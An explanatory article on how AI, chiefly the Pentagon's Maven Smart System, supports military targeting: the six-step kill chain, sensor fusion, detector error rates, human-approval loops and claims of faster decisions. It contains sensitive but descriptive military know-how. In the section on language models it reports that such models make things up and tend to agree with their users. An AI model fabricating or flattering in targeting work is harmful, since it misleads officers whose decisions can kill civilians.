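# AI in military targeting: how it speeds up combat decisions, and what keeps it from firing on its own

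## The steps from detection to attack, and where AI enters them

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. Armed forces have used computers for parts of that work for decades. Since about 2017, when the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces, the software has also come to recognise vehicles in drone video, combine reports from many sensors on one map, and rank the aircraft and missiles that could reach a target. Most of this software can only recommend an attack, which a person has to approve before anything fires, but some weapons can attack without that approval.

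In an invented but ordinary case, a drone circles over farmland behind a front line. Its camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees, and software draws a box around it and labels it a possible missile launcher. A second program lists the weapons within reach and ranks a missile battery forty kilometres away first. An officer studies the video, checks what else is nearby, and approves the strike. The battery's crew fires. The drone is still overhead, and its camera shows what the missile hit.

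Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain, and the American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list dates to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to locate and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added to the list later.

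The chain from detection to attack could take under an hour well before Maven. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timeline of a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a residential district, at 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. About four fifths of the hour had passed before the aircraft turned. Hussein survived. A faster strike might have hit him if he had left before the bombs fell, but if the sighting was mistaken, it would only have bombed the wrong place sooner.

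### The launcher, step by step

In American terms, the launcher is a "dynamic" target because it was discovered too late to include in the day's plan of attacks. Targets known in advance go through "deliberate" targeting. The two processes have essentially the same steps and differ only in the time available, according to the U.S. Air Force's 2021 manual, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The descriptions of the six steps below come from that manual.

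Finding a target begins before the drone takes off, when commanders decide which areas to watch and what to look for. People then used to have to watch the video themselves. In Iraq and Afghanistan there were more cameras than trained analysts, and some drones recorded around the clock without anyone ever reviewing the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank. Object-recognition software now scans the video first. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, the software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and the analyst can start from the boxes. This saves analysts a lot of time watching empty fields, but it also influences what they notice, and they may completely overlook a launcher that has no box around it.

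The fix step has to establish what the object is and exactly where it is. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification. Staff work out whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend to do. "Possible launcher" is a guess at the second level and doesn't establish whose launcher it is. To find out, an officer may have to divert another sensor from its planned work to the trees, and analysts have to compare the sensors' data.

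They used to do much of that comparing by hand, sometimes from printouts collected at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are the recollection of a man with a stake in the program's success, not a measurement, but the complaint is an old one. Software can now overlay video, radar returns and intercepted signals on one map, though a person still has to confirm or reject the label.

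Tracking means keeping the vehicle in view until the attack. If it drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the staff go back to the fix step, or even to the find step. An operator can keep a camera on the vehicle by hand. Software can do the same while updating the vehicle's position, and it can also follow people using data that doesn't come from cameras. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that Israel reportedly has a system called "Where's Daddy?", which uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target is at a given place. Analysts can also trace a vehicle's movements backwards through recorded data to learn where it came from and whether there is a base worth attacking.

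The target step is often the slowest. Staff decide what effect they want (destroying the launcher, or only stopping it from firing tonight), choose a weapon, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, check the restrictions, and obtain approval. Calculation has long been part of this step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) explains that American planners enter a target's size, shape and hardness, along with the weapon's release altitude and angle of fall, into models that estimate the expected damage or the number of weapons needed. Newer programs can take the launcher straight from the map and rank the available aircraft and batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel. Before Maven, this meant moving information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

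A ranked list looks more certain than the estimates it is based on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each estimate holds for one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, that fairly small changes can make it wrong, and that it doesn't account for whether the weapon will survive to reach the target. Whether a ranking program corrects for any of these limits depends on how its developers wrote it.

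In the engage step, the staff confirm once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. In the example, the battery crew still has to act after the officer approves the strike. A commander may delegate approval authority to the head of an operations centre or to someone below, but for certain sensitive targets it stays with people above the commander of the whole joint force. Software shortens the step from decision to order. In the Pentagon's own demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target, compares the options and orders the strike without leaving the screen.

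The last step is assessment. The drone takes new images of the target, analysts compare the damage with what the commander wanted, and someone recommends a second attack or removes the launcher from the target list. AI can help analyze the images. Even without AI, commanders who are short of time sometimes accept a statistical prediction based on the weapon's known reliability and accuracy instead of checking the actual damage.

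In practice the steps overlap. A drone that carries its own missiles may find and fix a target almost in a single step, and its crew may attack without a long round of approvals. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that having less time to coordinate raises the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, sending two weapons to one target, and using whatever munition happens to be in the air.

### What the approving officer has to check

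Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against what and with which weapons a force may fight in a particular operation. They are not law, but they must comply with the law of war and may be stricter than it. They often require a higher commander to approve attacks on certain kinds of target, such as bridges or factories.

The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, churches and prisoner-of-war camps. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US commander responsible for a region approves the list, and intelligence agencies maintain the databases of medical, religious, cultural and other sites that the list draws on. A separate restricted list covers targets that a force may attack only under certain conditions, which sometimes include getting permission from whoever listed the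 target.

The law of war adds three basic duties, including distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the launcher is in a schoolyard, it is still a military objective, but the officer has to weigh the harm to the children and the building against the gain from destroying the launcher, and perhaps choose a smaller weapon.

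In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) defines precaution roughly as the duty to take all feasible steps, when choosing the means and method of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It calls for particular care near anything on the no-strike list. The United States declined to subscribe to the paragraph, objecting that the duty derives from proportionality, not from distinction.

Some of these checks suit a computer better than others. A machine will compare the launcher's coordinates with a no-strike list faster and more reliably than a tired officer, provided that someone has put the hospital on the list. Software can also estimate how many people are likely to be in the school at that hour, but judging proportionality means weighing the expected harm to them against the military advantage, and there is no formula for that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore ruled out making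 decisions about strikes that endanger civilians solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty estimates alone.

People keep these duties when they use AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law covers every means and method of warfare, including AI. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it added that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and that such tools should support human decisions and never replace them.

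### Decision support, fire control and the weapon

News reports tend to use "AI weapons" for three different things. One is the decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a military decision but is not itself a weapon. The program that boxed the launcher and the program that ranked the batteries are both of this kind. Blanchard and Bruun divide the work of such software into describing (here is a vehicle), predicting (it will probably move after dark) and prescribing (use this battery). Its output goes to a person, so if it mislabels a milk tanker as a launcher, someone has to believe the label and act on it before the error kills anyone.

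Fire control is older and gets less attention. It consists of the sensors, computers and launch circuits that calculate where to aim a weapon and when to release it, and carry the firing command to the launcher. It can work without any assessment of whether the target is worth attacking. In the example, it is part of the missile battery, and the crew operates it.

A "fire and forget" missile steers itself to its target with no further help from the people who launched it. The Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. With an autonomous weapon, people give a general description of what to attack, and the weapon selects the particular object itself after activation. This need not involve any AI. Some experts count landmines as autonomous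 weapons, for example.

The three are easier to separate on paper than in a command post, because wiring and settings can join them. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Both modes use the same missiles and radar. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that it makes more sense to examine how a force has configured a system, whether the software is connected to a weapon, and whose authorisation it needs, than to sort products into fixed categories. That seems right, because a program that recommends targets becomes part of an autonomous weapon once someone connects its output to the fire control and stops requiring an officer's approval.

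### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the officer's role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, as in the example, the system cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. For example, the battery might fire at the launcher after a countdown unless the officer pressed a cancel button. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets after activation with no person able or required to step in. An officer might send a drone to search twenty square kilometres for launchers and learn only afterwards what it had found.

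These labels are informal. They roughly match official classes of weapon in US policy, but there is no general agreement on them as legal categories (Outlook India, 2026). They also don't show how carefully a person reviews a target or whether anyone can stop the attack. An officer who studies the video for ten minutes and an officer who clicks "approve" on the fortieth box of the hour are both in the loop. So is the crew of a fire-and-forget missile, although nobody may be able to call the missile back. Since one Patriot battery can change modes, a label fits a particular use of a system better than it fits the system itself.

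The labels therefore leave two questions about the launcher unanswered. The first is which of the six steps now take less time, and whether that time was saved on fetching and copying data or on checking it. The second is what prevents the launcher from firing on the recommendation on the officer's screen without approval. It could be a missing connection, a software lock, a written order, or only the crew's habit of waiting for approval.

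## How sensor data becomes a list of targets

The Maven Smart System (MSS) has the most publicly available detail, although much of it comes from the people who build or sell the system. Between the sensor and the officer's screen, the software detects objects in the feeds, locates them and tracks them over time. It then compares each object with existing records, ranks the results and proposes a weapon.

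### How a video project became a targeting platform

MSS grew out of the much smaller idea of relieving the analysts who watched drone video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the program comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the interview's guest, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

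Drew Cukor wanted software to do the first pass. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This convinced Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

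The first version reached American special-operations troops in Somalia later that year, and they soon disconnected it. One problem was that the algorithm examined each frame of video separately. It might recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the labels flicker, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The Maven team sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the operators and adjust the display. The marker's shape mattered, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder that an outlined box would leave visible. Then, during a live raid, the algorithm marked somebody hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

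Google supplied algorithms in this period, and Cukor hoped it would also build a map to display their output, a sort of Google Earth for war. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018. The company chose not to renew its contract, which ran out in 2019. Another firm maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that firm and stopped the work.

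Cukor had meanwhile taken his map to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with other companies, and the pilot became MSS. Kraus and CSIS both say Palantir joined shortly after Google decided to leave. Pigman dates Palantir's entry to 2024, but that is the year of the contract for up to $480 million mentioned in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

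In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing MSS for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises and that at least 21 software and AI companies took part. MSS is therefore better understood as a shared display fed by many suppliers' algorithms than as a single AI. CSIS similarly places the target-recognition algorithms in the wider Maven program and describes MSS as drawing on their output along with many other feeds.

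Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the system its first large test. The corps sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that the United States was picking targets. They often came with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 267 on the busiest day. A senior Pentagon official said that by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using MSS, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

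### Putting the feeds on one map

In 2024, 179 data sources fed MSS at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. In Ukraine the system also took in social media, and a video of a missile explosion posted by a member of the public could set off an alert, according to Hendrix.

Many military sensors use their own data formats. A drone sends a stream of images, a radar sends a distance and a direction, and an intercepted radio call may give only a rough area. Fusion software generally converts each of these into an entry with the same fields: what the object might be, where it was and when, how certain the estimate is, and which sensor supplied it. The time matters because objects move. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre every minute, so a minute-old radar report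 and a fresh video frame show the same truck in positions a kilometre apart. Unless the software corrects for this, the map shows two trucks, or the radar report is matched to the wrong truck.

People use "fusion" for two different things. In the simpler kind, the software lays the reports over one map and a person decides which belong together. In sensor fusion in the strict sense, the software groups the reports itself and calculates a single estimate from them. MSS clearly does the first. It is less clear how much of the second it does, and Probasco left the technical details out of her study because the system was in operational use.

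MSS adjusts the data and the screen to each user's role and security clearance, which allowed NATO members to join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Two officers looking at the same farmyard can therefore have different evidence about it.

### From a box to a track

Detection is the oldest part of Maven. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the American technology-policy group SCSP, calls it the program's core function. Developers show a neural network images in which people have labelled the objects, and the network adjusts itself until its own labels mostly match theirs. Training one algorithm may take 10,000 such images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book.

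For each new image, a detector of this type typically produces a box, a label and a score for how strongly the object resembles that label. Someone has to set a threshold, the minimum score at which a box appears on the screen. Lowering it finds more of the launchers but also marks more milk tankers, while raising it reduces the false detections but misses some launchers. No threshold avoids both errors, and the right compromise depends on whether an analyst has time to check many false detections.

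The detector also depends on the examples it learned from. When the war in Ukraine began, Maven's models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Engineers gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and retrained the models overnight. Training images can be hard to get. When the team wanted to build a detector for submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission.

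To convert a box on a video frame into a location on the ground, software combines the drone's position, the direction of its camera and the height of the terrain. An error in the recorded camera angle shifts the calculated location more as distance increases. If the drone is five kilometres away, an error of one degree shifts the location by almost 90 metres, which could place a launcher in the neighbouring farmyard when it is actually among the trees.

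Users may not notice the error, because a wrong coordinate looks as exact as a correct one. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the missile hit the Americans who had called for it. The device had no AI, but an automated system that passes coordinates along faster would have passed these along too.

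Tracking software then joins separate detections into a track. It usually predicts where a vehicle should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that point, and treats it as the same vehicle if it matches well enough. This removes some of the flickering that annoyed the operators in Somalia, because a track can continue through a few frames in which the detector misses the truck. A long gap ends the track, and the software may swap two similar trucks when they pass each other. On small unmanned boats, sea spray on the lens sometimes made Maven's algorithms lose the ship they were following.

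### From tracks to a ranked list

Besides the yellow boxes, the MSS screen has blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Once an object and a protected site both have coordinates, the software compares them simply by measuring the distance between them.

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers identified and located potential targets, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest by priority and assigned them to firing units. MSS carried each request through the chain of command for approval. The software's method for weighing one target against another is not public. A commander might rank launchers above supply trucks, or rank a truck first because it will be gone in five minutes. Either choice is a military judgement that somebody has to make before a program can apply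 it to a thousand tracks.

A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes weapons. Besides time, distance and fuel, it considers an aircraft's munitions and the location of friendly troops, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Suppose an armed drone overhead could strike the launcher in one minute, a rocket battery in four, and a fighter in nine, with enough fuel to wait another ten. The drone ranks first by time. But if it is the only aircraft watching the launcher and has one missile left, an officer may prefer to use the battery and keep the drone to track the launcher and check the damage. The ranking will reflect that consideration only if a developer or user has told the program about it.

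MSS can send the result as data to another machine. In a recent Scarlet Dragon exercise, according to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket-launcher crew received targeting data through MSS while practising loading the launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports an example that a Palantir representative gave the defence publication Janes in May 2026, in which the company's platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot still had to release the missile.

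The evidence for these functions is uneven. Probasco's team, which interviewed soldiers and developers and watched a development exercise in June 2023, provides outside testimony that MSS highlights images and moves requests between analysts, commanders and firing units. The evidence for the smooth sequence from yellow box to ranked weapons to strike order comes mostly from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir. A demonstration can show that a function exists, but not how often the first weapon on the list was a bad choice or how the software behaves when half the feeds have stopped.

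### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came to MSS later. In Manson's account, computer vision finds the launcher in the video, and the language models speed up the work around it.

Analysts can use the models to ask questions in ordinary language. Instead of setting filters on a map, an analyst could type "which of these vehicles were near the bridge last night?" Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and draft possible courses of action for a commander to compare.

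Anthropic's model Claude did this work in MSS when the war with Iran began in 2026, though the Pentagon has since moved to replace it after a dispute over limits on its use. Palantir's software connects the model to the data. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed list an assistant for analysing uploaded documents, a tool for building interactive assistants, and another for creating functions based on language models without writing code. Another feature helps staff with the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. Working through these rules is notoriously slow, and a language model that finds the right policy could save more time there than in the strike itself.

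Most of what is known about what an officer sees when asking for a plan comes from Palantir's promotional material. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and sends one forward from the same window. The scenario was invented, and the video showed planned features. In the examples in a March 2026 Palantir blog post, MSS receives detections from outside systems and drone sensors, and an AI assistant answers questions about them and recommends next steps. Neither the video nor the post is a test of whether the recommendations were good.

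Manson points out that language models make things up and tend to agree with the person asking. They also repeat errors in the detections they are given. If a detector mistakes the same milk tanker for a launcher every morning at six, a language model may report regular launcher activity at dawn. The summary may read well, but the analyst would have to go back to the video to see that it came from a poor image.

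### Other armies' systems

The Ukrainians who received the points of interest also have their own shared map, Delta, which combines drone video with troop reports and other intelligence. It does much the same basic job as the MSS map. The main difference in 2022 was that the Americans could draw on their own satellites and on cloud computing that cost about $1 million a month.

Several American allies are buying MSS instead of building an equivalent. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and Poland has signed a contract for the software (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Using the same software makes it easier for allies to share targets, but it could also spread one faulty model or record to several armies at once.

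Israel's reported "Where's Daddy?" system uses phone locations, so a phone that now belongs to someone else is a more likely source of error than a misread image. With both images and phone locations, the officer sees a record of the enemy rather than the enemy directly. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) makes a similar complaint, that war has increasingly become a fight with a one-dimensional digital representation.

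### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

In an invented example, a region has 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other 99,900 vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9 percent, are right.

Launchers are so rare that even a small error rate on other vehicles produces far more false flags than correct ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a launcher as to flag another vehicle, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent.

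A second sensor, such as a radar, then checks the flagged vehicles with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags about 90 of the 95 launchers and only about 10 of the 999 other vehicles. This raises the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher by another factor of 95, so about 90 percent of the double-flagged vehicles are launchers. That improvement is the best argument for sensor fusion, but requiring both flags means missing about 10 launchers instead of 5.

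The improvement depends almost entirely on the two programs making errors independently. Suppose that 100 of the 999 false alarms are ordinary trucks at a depot that once housed launchers. A database still lists the depot as a missile base, and both programs consult that database when they label a vehicle, so the second program confirms all 100 trucks. It still rejects nearly all the other 899 false alarms, but the final list contains about 109 ordinary vehicles and 90 launchers, so fewer than half the entries are correct. If the second program repeated every answer of the first, the improvement would disappear.

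| Evidence required | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two detectors sharing 100 false alarms | 90 | 109 | 45% |
| A second detector that repeats the first | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The officer's screen could look the same in the last three rows, with two sources agreeing on each vehicle. Old records could realistically cause this, because buildings change use. The school that US forces reportedly hit on the first day of the Iran war was in a former military complex.

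Other shared errors are less obvious. If the same shadow makes a tanker look like a launcher in a hundred frames from one camera, those frames provide far fewer than a hundred independent checks. An inflatable decoy may fool a camera but not an infrared sensor, because it has no warm engine. A more expensive decoy with a heater and metal reflectors could fool the camera, infrared sensor and radar together.

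Analysts can also improve the odds that a flag is correct by searching where launchers are likely to be. If they can narrow the search to 2,000 vehicles that include 80 of the 100 launchers, the original detector flags 76 launchers and about 19 other vehicles, so about 80 percent of its flags are right without a second sensor. However, the 20 launchers elsewhere go unexamined, and the calculation assumes that the intelligence about where to look was correct.

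### How accurate military detectors have been

Both error rates in the example are lower than most of those reported for Maven. The early reports vary widely. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that an algorithm for drone video in the Middle East reached about 80 percent accuracy a week after its trials began in December 2017. By contrast, more than half the detections in Somalia at about the same time were wrong. These results could both be accurate, since the places and probably the measures were different, but the 80 percent figure should not be taken to represent the program as a whole.

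Terrain alone could change how well the models worked. The Economist's review reports that models with a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people were walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Developers were able to improve it quickly, but engineers were present at the exercise, and such fixes may be harder at the start of a war somewhere new.

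In a 2024 comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to a DeepLearning.AI article, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The training data leaned heavily towards deserts, and Maven's rate dropped elsewhere. These percentages don't measure false alarms, which the launcher example shows are at least as important. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 4,000 over an area of 20 by 20 kilometres.

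The models have certainly changed since then. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since 2024, but it gives no error rate. The newer evidence is mostly anecdotal and mixed. In video shown to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025, Maven's algorithms recognised Chinese destroyers some of the time. In March 2026, however, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones intended for a war in the Pacific, partly because the software was hard to fit to so many different aircraft and boats. Outsiders can't easily check how well the systems work, because Maven's budget is classified and the program has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Many of the public figures also come from Manson's reporting, so two articles that give the same number may share a single source.

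Human analysts also make mistakes, and theirs often take longer to discover. Just before one drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had been walking into view for 40 seconds. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, it detected him in less than a second. A person and a detector that miss different things would make a good pair of sensors, as in the launcher example. That benefit shrinks if the analyst looks only where the software has drawn a box.

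## How much faster decisions have become

Claims that AI has sped up targeting mix three measurements: the time from detecting a target to deciding on it, the number of targets a force handles per day, and the number of people it needs to handle them. One can improve without the others. A headquarters that doubles its staff may handle twice as many targets a day, even though each one takes as long as before. If it replaces half its analysts with software, it needs fewer people but may not fire any sooner.

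The number of targets a force handles each day doesn't show how long each decision takes. Suppose a force handles 1,000 targets a day and each takes three days from detection to decision. About 3,000 targets are then in progress at any moment, and the force finishes one every 86 seconds on average, even though each one takes three days.

### Time from detection to decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 Iran war that AI had reduced the time for some processes from "hours and sometimes days" to seconds. It is unclear from the quotation which processes he meant. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a March briefing in which Cooper said the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. That claim is more modest, because sifting data is only part of making a decision.

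In 2024, Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, took Cooper's remark about hours and days as apparent confirmation that US forces had reached that rate. But Cooper was talking about how long a process takes, which can't confirm how many decisions anyone makes in an hour.

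The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in 2025. In each round, several companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks writing software for one small part of battle management, and military crews try it in simulated fighting. The Air Force said the software in the first round made decisions seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

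In the second round, in July 2025, the software had to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Developers first watched crews do this without help. The final runs compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews alone.

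Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put it at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, said the software generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense compared plans produced per second and got a 400-fold difference. Comparing only the wait for a set of plans gives 120-fold. The 400-fold figure counts extra plans as extra speed, even though an officer dealing with one launcher needs only one good plan.

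The Air Force rated the software about as accurate as the crews. If the error rates are equal, software that produces thirty times as many options also produces thirty times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each produced about 300 solutions per problem for about 20 problems in an hour, a total of more than 6,000 per tool, which is more than any officer could read. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the error rate among the top few matters more than the overall average, but the Air Force's announcement doesn't give the rate for the top few.

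Some of the errors were also hard to spot. The general gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

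The third round, in September 2025, had the most impressive results. American, Canadian and British crews had to produce whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling aircraft and electronic support. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public-affairs article.

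The conditions of the experiment favoured the software, as Ohlund partly acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare for people trained mostly in air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and remember about 20 pages of new material under time pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use, which somebody would have to find time to do in a war.

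The 97 percent was also the best tool's score, compared with the crews' overall result. The organisers introduced weather effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the score is weak evidence that the software had learned to account for cloud. Still, crews in a new war could well face unfamiliar problems and forget what they had read, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

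In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three successive tasks in a larger experiment. Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). However, his team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said afterwards that analysts were still working on the data (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official article by Henley on another round, says that AI can significantly accelerate the kill chain but gives no times or error rates.

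An Army brigade decided against using AI to develop courses of action, the task that the third DASH round had tested. After an April exercise in Louisiana, its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell of the 101st Airborne Division, said that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that he left this work to his staff (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). The brigade instead used language models to analyse its mission and draft orders. It could issue a first warning order less than half an hour after receiving the division's orders, and its battalions had their own orders ready 72 hours ahead of time. They used much of the time that the software saved to rehearse and build more obstacles rather than to attack earlier.

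### Targets handled per day

The most dramatic figures come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), who told Katrina Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. Accounts of Manson's book differ on whether the increase was in strikes, capacity or speed. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya writes that American forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets to hitting 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) describes 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could process. CSIS reports tenfold and fivefold increases in targeting speed.

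The figure of 5,000 targets a day most plausibly refers to targets processed, because the United States struck far fewer than that in Iran. It hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures that Pigman cites. Klare gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

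| Targets per day | Average interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | More than 14 minutes | NGA claim, before computer vision |
| 300–500 | 3 to 5 minutes | Iran, after three weeks |
| About 340 | 4 minutes | Iran, average over 38 days |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | Iran, first day; also the NGA claim for computer vision |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | NGA claim, with language models |

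CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. But that day was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). If that comparison also counts targets, American forces could strike more than 500 targets in a day well before Maven existed. A baseline of 100 targets a day may be fair for a smaller campaign, but it is too low for the opening of a large war.

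### Staff needed per target

The main evidence on staffing comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell. The corps used a cell of about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000. That would be a hundredfold reduction in labour, but it isn't evidence of greater speed, because the smaller team only equalled the older one.

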